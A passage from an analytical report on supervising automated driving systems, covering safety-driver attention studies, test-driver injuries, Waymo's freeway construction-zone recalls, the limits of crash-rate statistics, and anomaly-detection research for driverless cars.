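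Test cars are closer to traded control than to shared control. Uber's ADS, for example, disengaged as soon as the driver steered, braked or accelerated. Shared control might keep a safety driver more involved, but if the driver helps steer through every turn, the recording no longer shows how the ADS drives by itself.

The experiment provides little evidence about vigilance because participants had good reason to stay alert. The researchers had told them that the automation could cause collisions and that they would need to intervene, and then gave them eight failures in about 14 minutes, more than one per mile. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method and do not generalise from them to drivers in general.

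*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023), a small study in Sydney, addresses the problem of attention over time more directly. Seven people took turns as the safety driver of an instrumented car, for 25 laps in total. An infrared camera recorded which way the person's head was pointing, while the car's cameras and lidar located nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The researchers calculated what share of these road users the person had faced at a busy T-junction, giving half weight to any at the edge of the person's view. A clustering algorithm then sorted the laps into "regular" and "low" attention.

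All seven people showed regular attention on their first lap. Four showed low attention on the second lap, and three did on the third. Only one person drove more than three laps, and that person's attention was low on most of the later ones. Overall, attention was low on 10 of the 25 laps.

The pattern fits complacency, and it appeared quickly. But the algorithm had to divide the laps into two groups regardless of the data, and "low" only means low compared with the other laps. The camera tracked heads, not eyes. The count also included parked cars, which a person who has just driven past them may reasonably ignore. The study included no staged failures, so it cannot show whether the people in the low group would have missed one.

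Neither experiment measured how likely a trained, working safety driver is to miss a dangerous failure after hours without one, which is the second number in Koopman and Osyk's product. It is hard to say whether professionals would do better or worse than the volunteers. They know their system's weaknesses and practise taking over, so they may react faster than Delft's volunteers. But they also repeat the same routes for months, and if attention can slip by the second lap, a driver on the seventy-third has had far more opportunity to become complacent.

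### Failures that attention cannot catch

A safety driver may also be unable to correct an ADS that brakes hard for no reason, because the braking throws the driver forward before they understand what is happening. In late summer 2026, TechCrunch reported on injuries to test drivers, using data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The data include at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Most were sprains, whiplash and similar injuries.

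Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, accounted for eleven of the injuries in 2025. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026.

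These counts come without mileage figures. Gizmodo notes that injuries rose as the companies expanded into new cities and drove more test miles, so the rate per mile may not have risen. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* points out that the data are also incomplete, because OSHA requires employers to report only some injuries.

According to Engadget, the cars often braked for debris that was not there. Uber had tried to prevent such braking with its one-second delay. Making an ADS quicker to brake will injure some test drivers and risks rear-end collisions, while making it slower increases reliance on the driver to notice real hazards. Better perception would reduce both problems, but an ADS still in testing does not have it yet.

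### Training, monitoring and a second person

Training probably helps most with the takeover itself. Drivers can practise emergency braking, learn where the ADS tends to fail and rehearse the company's procedures. The Tempe driver had taken such a course but still looked away from the road. One case cannot show how often training fails, but a company would be unwise to treat a completed course as proof that a driver is still attentive months later.

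*Shift limits* address fatigue. Gerling Konrad and colleagues list passive fatigue and long driving times among the main causes of poor alertness. They cite an experiment by Flynn-Evans and others in which supervising a self-driving vehicle exposed sleepiness that manual driving had masked. That supports shorter stints than an ordinary driving job would allow, but doesn't establish how short they should be. A limit would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash. The driver was about two and a half hours into her shift and had been driving for about 45 minutes, and investigators ruled out fatigue as a factor.

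*Gaze monitoring* would have had a better chance there. An alarm that sounded whenever the driver looked down for three seconds would have gone off seven times in the last three minutes, and a supervisor receiving those alarms could have stopped the test. Even the last alarm might have prevented the crash. It would have sounded about three seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 56 metres away. Hard braking on that road would have stopped the car in about 22 metres, leaving the driver around 1.7 seconds to look up, see Herzberg and react. That is tight, but even a late response would have reduced the speed of the impact.

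Simple alarms of this kind cannot detect a driver who is facing the road and thinking about something else. The Sydney system is designed to come closer to detecting this by checking whether the driver looks towards particular road users. So far it has only analysed recordings after the drive, and its developers have not tested whether a warning based on it restores attention. It also does not detect drowsiness.

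*A second person* gives the crew another chance to see a hazard. If two people each missed 20% of failures independently, together they would miss 4%, and the rate in the second row of the invented table would fall from one unmitigated failure per 50,000 miles to one per 250,000. Real crews will do worse, because each person may assume that the other is watching. Templeton is more optimistic. He argues that company makes the work less boring, that people seldom stop paying attention completely beside a colleague, and that the second person can watch the road while the first takes a few seconds' break. His reasons are sensible, but he offers no measurements.

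After the crash, Uber returned to two-person crews, monitored drivers' attention in real time and kept Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available during automated driving. The NTSB found that the extra crew member and the monitoring began to address the deficiencies in oversight. Uber made several changes together, so its later experience could not show how much each one helped. Of these measures, the independent braking system has the best evidence behind it, because Volvo at least tested it in simulations of an actual crash. But as Templeton acknowledges, a driver who knows that the car will beep at a pedestrian has one more reason to look away.

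### Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat. In Koopman and Osyk's terms, this increases the share of failures that the employee cannot mitigate, because someone in that seat can at most stop the car. Stopping helps if the car is approaching a pedestrian at low speed, but is of little use if the car has drifted in front of an oncoming lorry.

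Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* quotes an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about once every 57,000 miles, over roughly 800,000 paid miles. That is about 14 crashes, and nearly four times the rate that Tesla gives for human drivers. The comparison is rough because 14 is a small number, people often do not report minor bumps, and the count includes crashes regardless of fault. The estimate also covers the ADS together with whatever supervision it had, so the ADS alone could be worse.

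### Is the risk to the public acceptable?

In his defence of supervised testing, written after the Tempe crash, Templeton accepts that testing puts the public at risk and asks how much risk is tolerable. Society lets teenagers learn on public roads, although they drive badly and each one's practice benefits only that teenager, whereas what one test car learns can improve the whole fleet. He would accept testing if the car and its crew together are clearly safer than an ordinary driver, whose rate he puts at roughly one injury crash per 2 million miles and one fatal crash per 80 million.

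That standard is reasonable, but it is hard for the driver to meet. If an ADS has one dangerous failure per 1,000 miles and every missed failure injures someone, the driver could miss no more than one in every 2,000 failures to match his figure for injury crashes. If half the missed failures did no harm, the driver could miss one in 1,000.

Templeton suggests measuring how often drivers miss failures, on the road or in simulators. To show with 95% confidence that a driver misses fewer than one in 2,000, a company would need about 6,000 staged failures with no misses. It would also have to space them far apart, because failures every few minutes would keep the driver alert and make the task much easier than the real job.

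Templeton also expects the errors of car and driver to be fairly independent, or even to offset each other, because drivers may concentrate harder in complicated traffic, where the ADS is more likely to err. This matters because a miss rate from staged tests applies on the road only if real failures are no harder to notice. Some will be harder, because darkness and glare can hinder both cameras and people, and a driver may relax on a nearly empty road just when the ADS misreads the one person on it. Templeton accepts that drivers become more complacent as the car improves, and that there may be a "valley of danger" in which an ADS is good enough to make even professional drivers complacent but not good enough to operate without them. Koopman and Osyk largely agree with him on this point.

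Michael DeKort, replying beneath the post, rejects the practice almost entirely. He argues that developers would have to run thousands of dangerous scenarios thousands of times each, that doing so on public roads would injure and kill people, and that at least 99.99% of the work should be done in simulation. He adds that a person who has lost track of the traffic needs 5 to 45 seconds to recover, but gives no source for the figure. His argument is strongest against relying on drivers who have stopped watching, since an attentive safety driver has not lost track of the traffic. Templeton anticipates the objection to road testing, arguing that nobody would trust a car that had not been proven on real roads.

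Another commenter's narrower proposal fits Tempe better. A person drives a sensor-equipped car towards hazards set up on private ground, and engineers then check whether the software recognises them. Uber did not need public testing to learn that people cross roads away from crosswalks, which happens every day. It could have staged such a crossing on a closed track, with a human driving, and seen the software's classifications change. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators after the crash that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

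## Unexpected situations that driverless fleets have mishandled

When a fleet runs without safety drivers, nobody in the car corrects its driving errors, and some of those errors end up in recall filings. A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report the defect and its planned fix to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. For a robotaxi, the fix is usually new software or a limit on where the car may drive, so several thousand cars may be recalled without any of them going to a workshop. The company writes the filing itself and has reason to keep it short, but the filing includes dates and identifies a defect. Most of the cases here involve Waymo, which also runs by far the largest US fleet, so its recall count is poor evidence that its software is worse than its competitors'.

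### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into freeway construction zones. The closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about them without relying on its cars to read the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures and response to them.

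On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger who went through a construction zone that month. He remembered construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car "sped up". This is one frightened passenger's recollection, but Waymo's filing also describes cars driving "at speed" in these zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and then paused its freeway routes.

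In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, all capable of driverless freeway operation. It described the defect as cars entering construction zones because the automated driving system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Waymo did not name the other hazards. The new software was meant to recognise the zones better, rank them more appropriately against other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

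Waymo resumed driverless freeway rides on 25 June, four days before the update reached the whole fleet. The first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. Waymo supplied the details on 2 July, a week after the rides resumed.

This remedy relies partly on the ability that had failed, because a car can slow down for a construction zone only after detecting that it may be in one. A low detection threshold helps, since a few stray cones could then be enough to slow the car. But if the ADS detects nothing unusual, the car continues at full speed and doesn't request help.

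More incursions followed in the autumn. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says they entered on separate occasions. They were part of a longer run of incidents. Citing Waymo's next filing, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Because the count starts on 1 October, it doesn't show whether any happened over the summer.

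On 6 November Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo had now tried three times to deal with closures, through better information in April, new software in June and less exposure in November, and cars had entered closed lanes after each attempt.

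On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide the same day. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its service on city streets, which provides more than half a million trips a week, continued.

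On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls that each appear to cover its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that as of 30 November Waymo was still working on a fix for that defect and was using the suspension as the remedy.

### Specialists back behind the wheel

Waymo told reporters that it would continue testing on freeways with "trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel". The return of these safety drivers shows that Waymo is not relying on the ADS alone on freeways for now, but it doesn't show that the ADS needs a safety driver everywhere. A closed lane on a city street also has cones and workers, but the cars approach it more slowly and stopping there is less dangerous.

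Having a specialist on board does not guarantee that the car stays out of a closed lane either. Incursions are rare for any one car, so a specialist may go months without seeing one, and Koopman and Osyk expect supervision to degrade in these conditions. The specialist also has little time to react, because a car at 65 miles per hour covers 29 metres every second and is past the gap between two cones almost at once.

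Supervised testing without an incident would be weak evidence that Waymo has fixed the problem. The fleet had 11 incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. If the test cars drive 5% as many freeway miles as the fleet did, meet closures at the same rate and run unchanged software, they would average about half an incident in 40 days, with a 58% chance of none. Testing would have to last around seven months to have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

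Waymo can do much better by sending test cars to closures it already knows about or by setting out cones on a closed track. Either way, the specialist has to wait long enough to see what the ADS will do. Taking over as soon as cones appear protects the road crew, but engineers then have to estimate in simulation what the car would have done. On a closed track with no workers, the specialist can wait without putting a road crew at risk.

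Before the DMV reconsiders the restriction, it wants Waymo to show that its cars notice and properly handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and similar complications without a safety driver, according to CBS News.

### Police who direct traffic

Emergency vehicles are on that list because of an incident on 6 November, the day after the Burlingame incursion. California Highway Patrol cars were conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, driving slowly in front of traffic to hold it back. A Waymo car tried to get past them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that route too.

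From the outside, this looks like a car overtaking slow vehicles. It is unclear whether the ADS failed to recognise the patrol cars, or recognised them but did not infer that everyone was meant to stay behind them. The June software included a better response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo said this improvement applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. If the ADS detected no sign of construction on Interstate 280, the improvement may not have applied.

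An earlier collision, on 8 May, led to the other November recall. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's description of the crash. Officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and one signalled the car to stop, which it did. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

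A human driver would have stayed put because an order to stop still applies when a lorry passes in front of the person who gave it. The ADS recognised the gesture but did not continue to act on it. Uber's software had a comparable weakness in Tempe, where it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time her classification changed. Waymo's school-bus recall also involves cars that stopped correctly but set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

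Waymo began sending out an update for hand signals in mid-September, about four months after the crash. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it finished on 6 November. The recall concerns officers and other emergency personnel at intersections, so there is no reason to expect the update to help with patrol cars on a freeway.

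### Floodwater and smoke

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo acknowledges that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The company recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop.

Slowing is a sensible response to a puddle. A car that stopped for every wet patch on a 40 mph road would be a nuisance, and other vehicles might run into the back of it. But slowing is not enough for deep water, where even a slow car can lose control. A safety driver would judge the depth by how far the water comes up the kerb or by what happens to the car in front, and would stop or turn round if unsure.

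Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the cars' operational design domain (ODD). It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. The cars' response to deep water stayed the same for the time being, and NHTSA asked Waymo to amend the filing with a description of the final remedy.

Such a limit works only if the company knows about the water before the car reaches it. In May, about a month after the change, Waymo cars encountered flash flooding in Atlanta. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* cites a local report that one car needed recovery, while Waymo said the flooding had temporarily held up a handful of others. Waymo paused its service there. Restricting the ODD in April was still right, because it took effect within hours, and safe software for judging floodwater presumably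 takes much longer to develop. But when the forecast or the map is wrong, the outcome depends on how the car responds to the water in front of it.

In July, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled more than a hundred vehicles because they did not identify smoke, after one of them had driven into an active emergency, Engadget reports. The short report leaves out what the sensors registered and what Zoox changed. Smoke is difficult for an ADS to handle because it can be harmless in itself and still be a reason to stay away. A car can usually drive through steam from a manhole cover, but smoke across a road may hide a fire crew. A person would probably tell them apart using other clues, such as flashing lights, hoses or people looking in the same direction.

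### Recognising, ranking and acting

An ADS has to recognise an unexpected situation, give it the right priority over everything else it is dealing with, and act on it for as long as it lasts. The incidents went wrong at different points:

| Incident | Where the ADS seems to have failed | What a safety driver would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | Recognition | Read the sign and stayed off the closed freeway |
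| Cones in the Bay Area | Recognition, priority or both | Treated the cones as a barrier and slowed down in lane |
| Traffic break | Unclear | Stayed behind the patrol cars |
| Officer's stop signal | Acting for long enough | Waited for a new signal |
| Floodwater | Acting strongly enough | Stopped and found another route |
| Smoke | Recognition | Kept clear until it was obvious what was burning |

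Priority is the least intuitive of these. Suppose a lorry brakes hard in front of a robotaxi, next to a lane that a crew has closed. The planning software gives each possible path a penalty and chooses the lowest. Staying in lane gets a penalty of 10 because of the risk of hitting the lorry. Swerving between two cones gets 4 for crossing the line and nothing for the risk of a collision, because the lane beyond the cones looks empty. The software picks the closed lane, even with a perfect view of the cones. (The numbers are invented, and Waymo has not described its planner in these terms.)

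To prevent this error, engineers would have to raise the penalty for crossing the cones rather than improve the cameras. With a penalty of 50, say, the car would brake behind the lorry instead. But when a worker waves traffic past the cones, the car has to take a path it would normally reject, and if the penalty is too high, it will stop and block the road. No fixed penalty is right in both situations, so the software also needs to infer what the worker wants.

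A failure to recognise the closure needs a different repair, such as more examples of closures in the training data or advance information from the road authority. Waymo's "and/or" in the June filing matters because, if some cars missed the zone and others saw it but ranked it too low, fixing one problem would not fix the other. The new software was meant to address both, but either could still have caused the autumn incursions. Rivers and Wilkins do not report enough of the November filing's reasoning to determine which did.

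A safety driver would have handled all six incidents in much the same way, by braking or not moving off, without needing to know the cause. Engineers need to know whether the ADS missed the cones or ranked them too low, and they can find out only if the log records what the ADS had recognised and which paths it was evaluating when the driver took over.

### Why crash rates can look so good

Waymo's crash figures are much better than readers might expect from this list of incidents. According to Engadget, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, found that Waymo's robotaxis were in roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. Waymo itself reports 94% fewer accidents with serious injuries, and Rivers quotes a more recent company claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

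These percentages are compatible because the IIHS figure covers crashes in general and Waymo's covers only serious ones. The IIHS result deserves more weight as a check because it comes from outside the company. It shows a smaller reduction than Waymo's figure, though still a large one.

Engadget does not give the baseline for either comparison, and the choice of baseline can change the result a lot. Suppose robotaxis have three crashes in a million miles, counting every bump. If human drivers report four crashes over the same distance, the robotaxis have 25% fewer. If the human drivers also have two bumps that they don't report, the true reduction is 50%. The baseline also depends on the roads, since a mile on a freeway and a mile in a city centre carry different risks. It depends on the drivers too, because an average that includes drunk and exhausted people is easier to beat than one limited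 to sober, rested people. Waymo calls its benchmarks "statistically comparable", which suggests that it adjusts for some of these factors.

A growing fleet can have more crashes even as its crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

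The IIHS's 65% figure is also limited as evidence about freeway closures. It covers 2025, and Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public in November of that year, so nearly all the trips behind the figure must have been on other roads.

Even an up-to-date average could hide the problem. For example, a hypothetical fleet might have 70 crashes in 100 million miles, 65% fewer than the 200 that human drivers would have had. It might then drive another 10,000 miles alongside closed freeway lanes, where human drivers have 20 crashes per million miles and the fleet's rate is 50 times higher. Human drivers would have 0.2 crashes there, and the fleet would have 10. The fleet's total would rise to 80, still 60% below the human figure. A company could accurately report that number while its cars endangered road crews.

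Crash rates also leave out incidents without a collision. Waymo says none of the 11 incidents in the autumn caused a collision or injury, and its June filing mentions no collision in the 13 incidents of April and May. All 24 could therefore be missing from the crash statistics. A car that blocks a fire engine or stops at a dark traffic light during a power cut would be missing too.

The lack of collisions is encouraging, but 24 incidents are too few to show that incursions are harmless. If one in ten led to a collision, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 24. The evidence is even weaker because the incidents came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. If the workers happen to be further down the road one night, every car that enters that closure is less likely to hit them.

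The clusters also show that, unlike the human drivers in the comparison, robotaxis running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones. People drive into closed lanes too, but for different reasons, and one driver's confusion does not usually spread to the next. A fleet can be better than most drivers at avoiding distraction, speeding and running red lights, and still fail repeatedly in one unusual situation until someone changes the software or takes the cars off that road.

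A regulator would need to know how many closures the fleet passes safely to judge how badly it handles them. Waymo said in May that its cars navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have done so about 400,000 times in the 40 days to 9 November, or more than 36,000 times for each incident. But Waymo's figure does not separate freeways from city streets. If only 1% of those zones were closed freeway lanes, the cars would have mishandled about one in every 360. Comparing the fleet with human drivers would require the same rate for humans.

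## Detecting that a situation is abnormal

A driverless car can slow down for a closed lane, or request help with it, only once the ADS has detected something unusual. Developers can leave this detection to the driving software or add an anomaly detector, a separate program that runs alongside it and raises an alarm. The detectors researchers have tested find some of what a safety driver would notice, but they also raise a great many false alarms.

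### How a detector raises an alarm

Camera images give a detector colour, texture and writing. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, gives it the shape and position of surfaces. A detector may also receive the ADS's list of tracked objects, or internal data such as fault codes and the software's confidence in its own classifications. The choice of inputs limits what the detector can find. A detector that receives only tracked objects can detect a zigzagging car, but it will miss floodwater that the tracker does not list.

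The detector turns these data into a score *s*, which should be higher for more unusual situations, and raises an alarm when *s* exceeds a threshold *τ*. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) sets *τ* by estimating the distribution of scores in ordinary driving and picking a value that only a small share of them exceeds. If that share is 1%, a detector processing 10 video frames per second will raise a false alarm about once every 10 seconds on average, so a practical detector also has to smooth the score over time or wait for several high scores in a row. Raising *τ* also reduces false alarms, but it makes the detector miss more abnormal situations.

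An alarm can make the car slow down, stop or call a remote assistant. It can also just save the sensor data, so that engineers learn of a problem no safety driver was there to notice.

### Anomalies from pixel to scenario

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) sorts the anomalies a camera can record into five levels, from easiest to hardest to detect. The examples here come from *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022).

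| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image itself | Dirt on the lens |
| Domain | The general setting | A system developed in Europe drives in the United States |
| Object | A single thing | An animal |
| Scene | The place or grouping of familiar things | People on a billboard |
| Scenario | What happens over a series of images | A person breaks a traffic rule |

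The order of the levels has little to do with danger. Dirt on the lens can hide a child, while *One Ontology to Rule Them All* also lists at scenario level overtaking a cyclist, which happens every day.

Several of Waymo's failures belong near the bottom of the table. Cones across a freeway lane are familiar objects, but their arrangement matters. The officer's stop signal was a scenario-level problem because the officer was no longer in the image when the car moved off. Patrol cars holding back traffic also look ordinary in any single frame. A detector that examines one image at a time will probably miss both situations.

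In *3CSim*, Čávojský, Šlapak and colleagues (2024) built 32 unusual situations in a driving simulator and divided them differently, into three groups. In the first, an object looks like something it is not, as when a pedestrian wears a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. In the second, a road user behaves unexpectedly, for example by driving the wrong way down a one-way street. In the third, there is evidence of something that has not happened yet, such as a ball that rolls out ahead of a child. Detecting situations in the third group is valuable because it leaves time to slow down.

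### Inputs unlike the training data

The easiest score to compute uses the driving software's own uncertainty. A classifier gives each possible label a probability *p*, and the score is the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. If the software gives "cone" 98% and two other labels 1% each, *H* is 0.11. If the three labels get 40%, 35% and 25%, it is 1.08. This score might well have risen in Tempe, where Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. But neural networks can also give a wrong label a high probability, especially when an input is unlike anything in their training data, and then the entropy stays low.

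A distance score is meant to avoid this by comparing the new input directly with the training data. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, *z*, so that similar scenes get similar lists. The score is the distance from the new image's list to the nearest one in the training data, min‖*z* − *zᵢ*‖. It is therefore only as good as the network's choice of which scenes to place close together. If a construction zone with the lane open and one with the lane closed get nearly the same numbers, the detector cannot distinguish them.

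Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, used a method called Deep Isolation Forest, which measures how easily an input can be separated from the rest. They took 100 hours of test drives on European public roads and cut them into overlapping six-second windows. Each window became a row of features, including the relative change in speed, the weather, lane keeping and collision risk. Neural networks with random weights first transform the rows, which helps to expose unusual combinations. The algorithm then splits the data at random, again and again, until each row is alone. An unusual row usually needs fewer splits, so its score is

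*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*),

where *h* is the average number of splits it took to isolate the row and *c* is a normalising constant that depends on the sample size. With the 256 rows per tree that Le and colleagues used, *c* is about 10.2. A row that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only four scores 0.76.

A detector meant to find anomalies by itself still needs a lot of engineering, as the researchers' choice of features shows. Braking from 30 to 10 kilometres per hour is more often a sign of trouble than braking from 200 to 180, which is common, but speed drops by 20 in both cases. The researchers therefore divided the change by the higher speed, which gives 0.67 for the first case and 0.1 for the second.

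The evaluation had no labelled anomalies, so it used hand-written rules that flag situations such as heavy rain on a road that the sensors report as dry. These rules use the same features as the detector. The detector's agreement with them shows that it can find extreme values of those features, but not that it would find a closed lane, because none of the features describes one.

### Reconstruction and prediction error

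Another approach is to train a network to reproduce or predict ordinary driving and use its error on new input as the abnormality score. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. If engineers train it only on normal scenes, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones poorly.

Ji and colleagues combined three such detectors, which they call experts:

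- The *scene expert* predicts the next video frame from the previous four. Its score is 10 log₁₀(*E*), where *E* is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels, so a tenfold larger error adds 10. A second part reconstructs depth and motion. It ignores colour, because otherwise a car with an odd paint job would set it off.
- The *interaction expert* reconstructs the paths of two road users together, and its error should rise when, say, two cars approach each other without slowing enough.
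- The *behaviour expert* predicts where each road user will be over the next second. Each new frame brings a fresh prediction for the same moment, and the score measures how much these predictions disagree. A car that starts to skid makes them scatter.

The system puts the scores on a common scale, smooths them with a Kalman filter, and averages them. The filter weighs each new score against the recent ones.

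The researchers trained the system on the normal opening frames of 3,275 dashboard-camera videos from a public dataset, Detection of Traffic Anomaly (DoTA), and tested it on 1,490 other videos. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The full system reached 75.1%, against 68.4% for the best earlier method they tested, but it still scored the normal frame higher about a quarter of the time. Combining experts improved the results. The scene expert alone reached 71.4%, and adding the interaction expert raised this to 73.9%.

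Ji and colleagues also made their comparison stricter than earlier ones by not rescaling the scores within each video. Previous researchers had rescaled them so that the highest was always 1. Since every DoTA video contains an anomaly, this gave the detector part of the answer. A moving car cannot rescale its scores this way because it does not yet have the scores for the whole video.

DoTA consists mostly of collisions and vehicles that go out of control, and its labels place the start of an anomaly at the point when the accident becomes inevitable. An alarm at that point may be too late to prevent the crash. A robotaxi that drives between two cones into an empty closed lane might not trigger an alarm, since its motion is smooth and nothing nearby behaves oddly.

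### What other benchmarks measure

Several other public benchmarks test whether a detector can find unfamiliar objects. Some, such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, score detection pixel by pixel. AnoVox uses simulated data from several kinds of sensor and includes anomalies that develop over time, but Bastola, Pesé and colleagues point out in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that AnoVox still concentrates more on strange objects than on strange behaviour. A high score on any of these benchmarks would be weak evidence that a car can tell when familiar cones close the road ahead.

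A benchmark can also overstate how well a detector recognizes abnormal scenes. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) describes a pixel-level detector trained to separate clean roads from damaged ones, which reached an AUC of almost 100%. But the clean and damaged roads came from different datasets with different cameras, and the researchers concluded that the detector had mainly learned to tell the datasets apart. It also reacted to ordinary lane markings. A fair test needs normal and abnormal scenes from the same cameras and places.

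### Explicit rules and ODD limits

Engineers can write some limits down directly. For Waymo's early service in Phoenix, an ODD monitor might raise an alarm if the speed limit exceeds 45 miles per hour, if the rain is heavy, if there is a dust storm or if the car is outside the mapped area. In logical form,

alarm = (*v* > 45) OR (*rain* > *r*) OR (*dust*) OR (*outside map*).

The log then records exactly which limit the car crossed, which a distance score cannot show. Each limit still needs a sensor and a numerical threshold, so "heavy rain" has to be defined as something the car can measure. The formula also can't account for cones that a crew put down twenty minutes ago unless the software can detect them.

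Rules can also cover motion. For example, a rule can use time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has two seconds left. Bastola and colleagues used rules to label zigzagging, hard braking, tailgating and sudden turns in more than 14,000 simulated trajectories. Their limit for turns is a sideways acceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, taken from research on passenger discomfort. That is very low for an alarm, since a car going round a 15-metre bend at 5 metres per second (11 miles per hour) already reaches 1.7. But they used the rules only for labelling, and their learned detector then achieved an AUC of 90% on the labelled trajectories. They see rules mainly as a supplement to learned methods, because a rule often fails in cases its author did not foresee.

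A different kind of rule requires independent parts of the ADS to agree. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, put such a rule in what they call a function monitor and tested it on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park at Clausthal-Zellerfeld in Germany. The monitor works in four steps:

1. Calculate a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size.
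2. Discard every detected object outside the zone.
3. Compare the type, distance and size of the remaining objects in the lists from different perception models.
4. Raise an alarm if the differences exceed limits from the hazard analysis.

The researchers placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar model found a few points and no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor raised an alarm and triggered an emergency stop.

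The design calls for a majority of perception models to confirm each object, but the test car had only two. When the two disagree, there is no majority, so the alarm does not show which one is right. Stopping in response makes sense in a car park, but on a freeway, a car that stopped whenever its camera and lidar disagreed might be more dangerous than one that kept going.

The same car had an anomaly monitor, which uses autoencoders and related networks to check whether a camera image resembles the training data. When a person lay down in the road ahead, the monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car made an emergency stop. The researchers added the recording to the training data and repeated the scene. This time the perception model recognised a pedestrian and the monitor flagged nothing.

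Here a monitor replaces the safety driver's takeover in the test-and-fix loop, which is a sensible use of an alarm. But the second scene closely resembled the first, so the result does not show that the model would recognise someone lying half behind a parked car. And once the monitor stops raising an alarm, the ordinary planner has to stop for the person. Aslam and colleagues describe the tests as qualitative. They did not measure a false-alarm rate and have not yet validated the planned switch to a simpler perception system that does not use machine learning.

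### Vision-language models

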